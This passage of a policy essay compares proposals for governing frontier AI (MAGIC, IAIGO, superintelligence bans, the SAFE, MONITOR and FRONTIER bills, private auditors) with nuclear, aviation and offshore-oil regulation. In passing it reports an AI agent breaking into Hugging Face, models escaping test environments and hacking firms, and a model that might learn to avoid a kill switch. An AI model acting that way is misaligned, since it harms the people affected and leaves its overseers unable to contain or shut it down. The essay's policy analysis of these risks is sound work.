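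Computing power plays the role in this plan that uranium played in 1946, but less reliably, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this and would lower the limit over time. If the computing required halved every year, the limit would have to fall about a thousandfold in a decade, from 10^24 operations to 10^21, and the ban would cover work that far more people could do.

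Another difference from 1946 is that states controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, whereas private companies develop most AI. A single AI authority would have to take over or close down part of a large existing industry.

Christoph (2024) proposed a more complete merger in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*. The IAIGO, a United Nations treaty body, would enforce a moratorium on unauthorised AGI development, coordinate an international research programme that includes the leading projects, and oversee the release of the results. Christoph's technical thresholds for AGI include training runs above 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10^22 operations, which is less than a tenth of MAGIC's limit.

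| Plan | Who may build | Who inspects | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* | The Authority does the dangerous work; others do safer work under licence | The Authority | The Authority; no clear outside check on its own plants |
| *The Baruch Plan* | As above | The Authority | The Authority, with penalties for violators that no state can veto |
| MAGIC | Only MAGIC above the computing limit | Member states check one another's enforcement | MAGIC halts its own work; governments and cloud companies block everyone else's |
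| IAIGO | Projects in the programme that IAIGO coordinates | IAIGO | IAIGO's Executive Council, which also runs its operations |

MAGIC is less of a regulator than the other bodies, because national governments would enforce the ban, but it would still judge its own models. Hausenloy and colleagues briefly mention a monitoring agency that would check whether developers used the best safety techniques, but they give it no power to halt the consortium. Christoph puts safety standards under a Scientific Advisory Board, separate from the Executive Council. This separation offers some protection, although both bodies belong to the same organisation and have an interest in its success.

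### What a merger would gain

The consultants' point about knowledge applies at least as well to AI. People who train a frontier model see odd behaviour long before anyone writes a report, and regulators who worked alongside them could ask about it the same day. Regulators may have other ways to learn of it, but few would be as direct.

The same argument undermines the authority it supports. If outsiders cannot properly inspect work they don't do themselves, then nobody can properly inspect the authority, because nobody else does the work. Its member states would have to send auditors who knew less than the engineers they were auditing, which is the arrangement the consultants rejected. The consultants thought it unwise to shut outside experts out of the dangerous work, and including them would partly solve this problem. MAGIC would make that difficult, because its scientists would work in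 separate compartments, face prison for revealing secrets, and be unable to join similar projects after they left.

A merger should also allow faster decisions. An engineer who noticed a warning sign could take it to a director with the power to halt the training run that afternoon. A separate regulator would have to receive the report, understand it and issue an order, perhaps while the lab's lawyers objected. Baruch warned that "to delay may be to die". But the director could also let the run continue without consulting anyone, and would usually have promised somebody results. An outside inspector in the control room with the right to halt a run would provide most of the speed without a merger.

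Another argument for a single authority is that its head has no one else to blame for a failure, whereas two agencies that share a job can blame each other. The consultants hoped that an authority answerable for both progress and safety would consider both whenever it designed a plant. But responsibility has an effect only if somebody can discover the failure. A disaster would be discovered whoever was in charge, while a test that almost went wrong might not be if the people who ran it also wrote the only report on it.

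The consultants cared most about ending rivalry, which may also be the best argument for a world monopoly on AI. A lab with no competitors could spend an extra year on safety without being overtaken. But this works only once every serious competitor has joined or stopped, and a single national project would still face foreign rivals. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) notes that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for general AI in 2024. A few months later Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres. An attempt to end the race could therefore make it more dangerous while the attempt lasted.

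A successful monopoly would concentrate enormous power. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raised this objection to an open letter that called for banning superintelligence. He argued that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building it, so the ban would require an officially approved builder. Governments, which already have armies and police, would then control the most powerful technology ever made. The Marketing AI Institute quotes him as calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

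The planners of 1946 proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that a state that seized those on its own territory would get only a share. This works badly for AI, because a thief who copied a model from one site would have the whole model, although they would still need chips to run it. Every additional site would be another place to steal it from. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore preferred one very secure facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, although they were open to a network of fewer than ten labs. A single site is easier to guard, but it is also easier for one faction to control.

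### From one builder to none

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, has since moved away from the idea. In 2023 the paper described its aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". A year later he co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which proposed separate bodies for rule-making, research and disputes. By September 2026, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he was calling on governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. A coalition of strong countries would ban it at home and prevent anyone else from building it, using their control of the chip supply to verify compliance. "That does not mean a global regulator", he wrote, and he did not propose a shared lab either.

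Miotti did not explain the change, but his organisation's view of the Baruch Plan suggests a reason. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* says the plan failed because countries resisted giving up sovereignty, even when doing so would benefit humanity. A government can ban superintelligence on its own territory without giving up any sovereignty to a foreign authority.

Some politicians support the proposal. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, and The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had urged the prime minister to support such a law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own legislation, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for a ban too.

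A ban with no official builder avoids having an authority judge its own work, but it brings back the inspection problem of 1946. Miotti wants other AI development to continue for defence and commerce, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted training runs from ones that might lead to superintelligence, when both could happen in the same buildings and on the same chips. Under MAGIC, they would only have to measure a run's size, because any large run outside the consortium would be illegal whatever its purpose. A ban could copy that rule by adding a strict computing limit, but the limit would also stop some of the ordinary development Miotti wants to protect.

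## The case for overseeing private labs without building a public one

Neither Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence nor the main regulatory bills in Congress provide for a public lab to build advanced AI. Most of those bills assume that private companies will keep developing frontier models and that someone else will check their work. Overseeing private labs without building a public one is the closest of the three positions to current lawmaking, and it requires the least of governments.

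### What a government gains by not building

The simplest reason is that oversight costs less than a public lab. Guerreschi's public lab would have needed at least $15 billion at the start. The House draft of June 2026 would have given CAISI $100 million a year to evaluate models, so $15 billion would fund that work for 150 years. This comparison leaves out what companies would spend on audits and paperwork, but those costs would have to be enormous to close the gap.

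An overseer can also have too small a budget to do its job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI had the staff to test four models in a quarter and companies finished six, two would be released without anyone having decided they were safe.

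Private companies also employ most of the experts. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, and most of the researchers who could evaluate a frontier system work for the labs that build them. A public lab would have to hire hundreds of these people away, whereas an overseer needs fewer, so the shortage of experts is a good reason to leave building frontier systems to companies. But the shortage also makes independent oversight harder. Hatheway concludes from the same figures that nobody can really enforce the rules if the only competent auditors work for the companies being audited.

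Oversight should be quicker to set up than a public lab. Congress can give an existing department new powers in one statute, while a public lab needs chips, buildings and engineers before it produces anything, and an international lab needs a treaty first. The draft SAFE AI Act, now in Congress, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

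A government that owns no lab also has no model of its own to defend, so its regulator can delay a product without embarrassing a minister who funded it. Other pressures remain. AP reports that President Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market, and in June he ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. A regulator who blocked a model might therefore disappoint the president and the Pentagon even without a public lab.

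The usual reason for making oversight compulsory is that safety is a collective action problem, as Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, described it in October. Suppose two companies each find a fault that will take three months to fix. If only one stops to fix it, that company loses customers to the other, so both have a reason to carry on. A rule that binds both removes this disadvantage. Schiff also applied the argument to countries, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, but an American regulator can do much less about competition between countries because it has no authority over a Chinese developer.

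### What federal officials do now

Federal oversight of frontier models is formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in early June 2026, asks developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". It tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the cyber defence agency, to develop classified tests for choosing and assessing the models. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the order also rules out mandatory licensing before release.

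That same month, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to remove public access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models at the time. It did so by imposing export controls, which the Commerce Department later rescinded (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Commerce probably issued the controls as well, since it runs most American export controls on commercial technology. According to Anthropic, as reported in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access stopped on 12 June, the controls ended on 30 June, and users got the models back on 1 July.

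The episode supports the case for overseeing private labs in one respect, because a government with no lab of its own stopped a frontier model quickly. But it did so without a published safety standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued. Commerce said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", so the same thing could happen again.

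In June the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, so in practice officials were deciding who could use which models, although the order had ruled out licensing. By the end of July the White House had sent the labs a draft of the voluntary standards the order called for but had not published one, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

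In September the administration went back to relying on companies' promises. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which mainly calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump called it "morally binding" and has encouraged the industry to police itself. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline or hired a lenient auditor.

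### Four bills in Congress

Four proposals would replace these arrangements with law. They all leave the building to private companies, although one would first make the companies stop.

The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are released or used internally. Testing before internal use matters because the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI had not released. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

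The SAFE draft is also the first of these bills to deal with the pace of development. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved, or how much computing and other resources went into them. CAISI could also require people to keep meaningful control of the research, which would in effect forbid a company from letting AI do all of its AI research. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors want outside control because companies write their own rules while their models escape from test environments and hack other firms.

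Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under a statute, companies would at least know in advance who approves releases.

The FRONTIER Act relies more heavily on safety plans that companies write themselves. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version would require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these plans. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to continuously assess whether their safeguards are adequate. A developer counts as very large if, over the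 preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Under these thresholds, a new lab that had spent $20 billion but earned only $1 billion would not need a verification organisation, even if it trained the most capable model in the world. It would need only a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own plan. The July version covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that figure but apparently not lower it. If better algorithms let developers build models with dangerous capabilities using less computing, the law would gradually stop covering those models.

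The standard for "good enough" is also lenient. A verification organisation would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects benefits worth $20 billion, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model causes $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes easily on a simple comparison of averages. Guerreschi's limit of one in a million would rule it out. The developer would also know the most about the benefits and have a strong incentive to overestimate them.

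Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, whereas the July version would have blocked new state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican co-author, had not signed on to the changes. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three Commerce Department bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

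Sanders and Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. The House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier example would perform that many operations in about 28 hours. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

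The pause has no fixed end, so Congress could prolong it for years by refusing to fund the department's staff. The permanent ban also depends on defining superintelligence, which is difficult. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured computer systems without permission. Depending on how many criteria a system has to meet, the ban might already cover the agent that broke into Hugging Face.

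| Bill | Who sets the rules | Who tests | Who can halt a model | When it takes effect | Certified oversight equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Emergency powers almost at once; most measures after 18 months | None in the sponsors' release |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each release | Hashim and colleagues give no date | None in Hashim and colleagues' account |
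| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Companies write plans; in the July version, an Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimum requirements | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Secretary, by temporary order in the July version | 180 days for the main rules in the July version | None in the July summary |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Standard names no separate tester | The bill itself imposes a pause, which the department enforces | The pause lasts until the department has staff and rules | None in The Standard's account |

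The bills differ most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model is ready for release, but its testers cannot tell whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to wait for approval. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer could release the model unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Secretary could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for another 90 days on a full one. After at most 135 days, the model could return unless the Secretary had new evidence.

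A licence is safer if testers are often unsure, but it gives officials more power to delay a harmless model or favour one company. Anthropic's draft bill, circulated in October, goes furthest in the opposite direction. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

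Anthropic had an obvious interest in that clause after losing access to its own products for 19 days. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi accuses the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. He quotes a milder critic, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who calls the draft weaker than FRONTIER on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. Bullock adds that someone who cares about safety might still want weaker powers if they expected a president to abuse stronger ones.

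On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more demanding proposal, which would put independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access" and let the government block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, Common Dreams reports. This would bring Anthropic's position closer to the SAFE draft, although the draft's evaluators would work for the government instead of being independent.

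None of these proposals seems to include a separate certifier for oversight equipment. The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that inspect developers, but not the equipment they use. The omission makes sense for a purely domestic law. An American regulator can enter an American company's offices, demand its records and fine it for lying, so it has less need than two rival states do for a sealed device that both sides trust.

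Even domestic rules may need some certified equipment. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Somebody would have to check that the switch worked, even on a model that had learned to avoid it. A more immediate weakness is that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that companies offer to others, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

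### Leaving the checks to private bodies

Some proposals would give private organisations a larger role than inspection. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set a target outcome, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper or less burdensome ways to meet the target, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to meet it.

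A private regulator can pay high salaries and change its methods without waiting for new legislation. Officials would need to judge only results, which usually takes less expertise than writing detailed technical rules.

But results are hard to judge when the worst ones are rare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a lax competitor's clients have a 1 percent chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has about a 99 percent chance of a clean record and the lax one about 90 percent. The government would probably see two clean records, and the lax regulator would probably have more clients because it was cheaper. Regulatory markets should therefore work better for frequent, measurable harms, such as fraud, than for the catastrophes that most of the bills in Congress address.

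California has considered two bills that rely on private certifiers or auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm. Certification would have been voluntary, with the legal protection as the incentive. That protection also meant that a careless certifier could weaken the legal position of anyone injured by a certified developer's model. AB 1405 would have enrolled AI auditors in a public state register. A register makes auditors easier to identify but does little to show whether their audits are any good.

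Illinois has its own frontier AI safety law, SB 315. The July summary of FRONTIER lists it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws the federal bill was meant to displace. Trahan's revision would keep such laws in force where they protect people better than the federal rules do.

In July Bloomberg reported that the administration might create an AI watchdog like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Google's FARO proposal, from the same month, also relied on private or voluntary checks. A body like FINRA can be much stronger than a voluntary pledge because it can write binding rules for its members and punish those who break them. But its strength comes partly from the federal agency that supervises it, and AI does not yet have such an agency.

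### When developers pay their auditors

One objection to private checking is that a developer who chooses and pays the checker will choose a lenient one. This problem is worse in frontier AI because checkers have so few potential customers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. If a checker works for two of them and fails a model from one, it could lose half its income and have only three other labs to approach, all of which would know why it had lost the contract.

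Anthropic's draft bill allows labs to pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but a lab could still hire a different evaluator the next year. Bullock credits the draft for employing auditors on a continuing basis and for better access to information. Continuing employment would help most if a lab needed the regulator's permission to end the contract.

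FRONTIER tries to discourage lenient audits. The bill would prohibit material misrepresentations in the verification organisations' reports, and an organisation that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the organisations were independent of the industry. These measures should deter outright lies, but they are weaker against an auditor who accepts every optimistic assumption, because each assumption may be defensible on its own.

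Better evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants cut their pollution.

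The experiment suggests that the conflict of interest is serious but that a regulator can reduce it without employing every auditor itself. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could assign the auditors. Rechecking would be harder for AI than for a chimney, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous and have no simple instrument to settle it. Random assignment would also help less with three or four qualified organisations than with a large pool of auditors.

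The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are so few labs, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. The SAFE draft would use government evaluators, whom developers could not dismiss. But the evaluators would answer to the executive branch, which banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend two models in June. A company that had quarrelled with the president might reasonably doubt that it would get the same test as its competitors. FRONTIER's July version offers some protection, because a developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court, and the Secretary would have to justify the order.

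## Does a body that promotes a technology regulate it badly?

The three main bills to create an AI regulator would put it in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business grow. Critics of such arrangements expect the regulator to go easy on the industry, and governments have broken up several agencies for that reason. The planners of 1946 thought instead that a body that develops a technology is better placed to control it. Economic theory gives the critics a good argument, but the historical cases support them less clearly than people often assume.

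### Why effort goes to the visible task

The theory comes from research on how to pay people who do several jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. They have a reason to drill the basic skills the tests cover and to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which nobody measures, so a fixed salary might produce better teaching.

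In the model, a worker divides effort *t* among several tasks at a personal cost *C*(*t*). The employer cannot see the effort, only a noisy measure of performance on each task. On average the measures equal *μ*(*t*), but luck pushes them up or down. The worker receives a fixed salary *β* plus a bonus for each measure, and *α* is the list of bonus rates. The whole package is worth

*α*ᵀ*μ*(*t*) + *β* − *C*(*t*) − ½*r* *α*ᵀΣ*α*

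to the worker, where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and Σ describes the size of the measurement errors. The last term is the cost of having one's pay depend on luck. For a badly measured task that cost is high, so the employer keeps the bonus low. The employer then has to keep the bonuses for well-measured tasks low as well, or the worker will abandon the badly measured one.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this to American government agencies, with Congress as the employer and budgets and hostile hearings in place of bonuses. He concluded that an agency will neglect a goal if it is hard to measure and interferes with one that is easy to measure. The US Forest Service, for example, neglected wildlife in favor of timber, which it could count. In his account, an agency can behave like this without being corrupt or captured, and even if it agrees with Congress about what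 matters.

Suppose an official at an agency with a dual mandate has 10 units of effort. Each unit spent on promotion earns 1 unit of visible credit, such as a minister's praise for a new power station. Each unit spent on safety earns only 0.2, because hardly anyone notices an accident that did not happen. If the official spends *x* units on safety, the total credit is

(10 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × 0.2 = 10 − 0.8*x*.

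The official loses 0.8 units of credit for every unit moved from promotion to safety. An official who wants as much credit as possible therefore puts all 10 units into promotion and earns 10 units of credit. An even split would earn 6, and working only on safety would earn 2.

Ministers would have to multiply the reward for safety work by five to match the reward for promotion, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. If they only tripled it, to 0.6, the agency would still put all its effort into promotion. Real officials would respond more gradually, but the larger problem is that ministers would have to base the extra reward on something they could measure. If they counted inspections, the agency might carry out many quick ones.

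Ministers could instead stop rewarding promotional work, which would have the same effect on the official's choice. Or they could give safety its own agency. An official there would still earn only 0.2 per unit, or 2 in total, but would have no promotional work to do instead. All 10 units would go to safety if the official was willing to work hard for a salary and little praise. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly found that an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest. They warned that employers can separate tasks less freely than their model assumes. A factory worker who makes a product also determines its quality, and an engineer who trains an AI model similarly affects its safety.

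Biber also worried about splitting agencies, since separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land would be silly. An alternative is to leave the work with one agency and let another block its decisions. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has this kind of power over federal projects that threaten endangered species.

The example also assumes that promotion and safety compete for effort, but sometimes they help each other. An accident can ruin an industry, so a far-sighted promoter should want to prevent one. However, an official who skips a safety check gets credit for promoting the industry this year, while the accident may happen under a successor.

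Separation can also fail without any change in the law. If a minister starts giving the safety official 1 unit of credit for each unit of effort spent on approving projects faster, the official faces the original choice again.

### Nuclear power, aircraft and Japan's reactors

The classic case is the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which from 1954 had to both encourage a private nuclear power industry and keep it safe. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a doctoral dissertation on regulators that have other duties, reports that critics complained for years that the AEC's rules were too weak to prevent a disaster or limit the harm from a meltdown. At public hearings in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts doubted the emergency cooling systems it relied on.

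Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency that was later absorbed into the Department of Energy. The NRC started work in January 1975. Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated found traces of the AEC's promotional attitude in the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff.

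The United States has had no comparable reactor accident since. The split may have helped, but so may the reforms that followed Three Mile Island, when plants retrained their operators and the industry created its own inspection body. These effects are hard to separate.

Congress took a different approach with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to promote civil aviation as well as make it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of being too close to the airlines. Later that year Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed a duty to promote aviation from its list of aims. In the example's terms, Congress tried to cut the reward for promotion without creating a second agency. But Biber found that the 2000 edition of the US Code still required the FAA's head to "encourage the development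 of civil aeronautics".

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification on its behalf, and had agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

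The FAA depended on Boeing's engineers, and Congress had encouraged it to delegate more work to them. Even if the 1996 reform was half-hearted, as someone who blames dual mandates could argue, those pressures would probably have produced similar mistakes under a mandate that mentioned only safety. The FAA's later behaviour supports this view. It became stricter after two disasters and a great deal of public criticism, although Congress had not broken it up. Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020, and after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited how many of the aircraft Boeing could build each month.

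Japan provides the best case for separating regulation from promotion. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, a parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

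By August 2011 the government had announced that it would move nuclear safety to the Environment Ministry. The plan changed over the next year, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 with more independence than an ordinary part of that ministry. It wrote stricter rules on earthquakes and tsunamis and applied them to existing reactors. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault underneath, although the government wanted more nuclear power by then.

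It is hard to imagine NISA making that decision. But the disaster changed much more than the regulator's place in government. It also angered voters and made a refusal politically possible. The new authority's accident record is even weaker evidence, because Japan had shut down almost all of its reactors, and accidents are much easier to prevent at idle plants. Carrigan notes that fewer than 5 percent of the reactors outside Fukushima were running in March 2012.

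### The oil regulator that America split and then put back together

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department created in 1982, sold leases for offshore drilling, policed rig safety and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. A 2008 report by the department's inspector general had already contained evidence of a scandal in which, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026), MMS employees accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and had sex and used drugs with employees of the companies they regulated.

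Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said that the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and split it into three. By October 2011, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leases, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected the money.

Regulation did become tighter. MMS had begun discussing safety management systems with the oil industry in 1991 but left the resulting standards voluntary. They became compulsory in 2010, after the breakup had begun. There has been no spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon since then, but that is weak evidence about the split's effect. The largest American offshore accident before Deepwater Horizon was in 1969, about 40 years earlier. If such disasters happen once every 40 years on average, there is nearly a 70 percent chance of going 15 years without one, even if the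 reform had no effect.

In April 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would reunite offshore energy leasing and safety regulation in a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department said the merger would reduce duplication and speed up permits. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, agreed that two overlapping agencies could cause "inconsistencies and delays". Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation because they thought the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The department completed the merger in July (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

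### Carrigan's case against blaming the mandate

Carrigan thinks the usual story about MMS is mostly wrong. The theory applies only if the same people, or at least the same managers, choose between two tasks. But MMS had kept tax collection and safety well apart from the beginning. The tax collectors worked mainly in Colorado, and the safety staff mainly in Louisiana, near the Gulf. The two groups had different skills and shared few computer systems.

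Tax collectors, who did not regulate rigs, committed most of the misconduct in the inspector general's reports. Officials also struggled to pass production figures from the safety offices to the revenue offices, so regulation, if anything, hindered tax collection. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarises this part of Carrigan's argument and adds that for years Congress questioned MMS mainly about revenue and passed budgets that favoured revenue over regulation.

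This refutes the claim that tax collection corrupted safety, but not the claim that leasing did. The officials who leased the seabed and those who regulated drilling belonged to one group, Offshore Energy, and worked closely together. Carrigan accepts that their aims could conflict, but he attributes the priority given to leasing to pressure from outside the agency. From the mid-1990s, presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more American oil. A law that reduced the government's charges for drilling in deep water led to record lease sales in 1997 and 1998. Shortly before the spill, President Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills".

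On this account, MMS cooperated with the industry because the politicians who oversaw it wanted it to. Middlebury's *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post from around the time of the spill, argues more bluntly that MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf states expected when it issued permits quickly.

Carrigan's evidence explains why MMS favoured production, but it does not rule out that the agency's structure contributed. Political pressure may work better on a combined agency. If one director runs both leasing and safety, a president can get more drilling by pressing that director, who then quietly asks the safety staff to be flexible. With two agencies, the head of the safety agency also has to give in, and can object in public. Carrigan doesn't claim that MMS was a good regulator. He notes that spills were at historically low levels until the agency's last year, but that a good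 record can conceal the risk of a rare disaster.

A dispute over Arctic drilling gives some support to his emphasis on politics. When the department announced the 2026 merger, it promised "no regulatory rollbacks", according to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*. In August, weeks after the merger, it proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling. This was the administration's second attempt, as Anchondo (2026) notes in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*. Critics of the merger had feared this kind of result, but the same president had sought the same change in 2020, when leasing and safety still had separate bureaus.

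Carrigan's findings also make the merger look odd. Revenue collection stays in its own office, as Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* explains. The government has therefore kept the separation that probably did least for safety and removed the one between leasing and safety, where a conflict was more likely. It did so while planning a large expansion of drilling, with a recent law requiring 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

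### A comparison of 144 agencies

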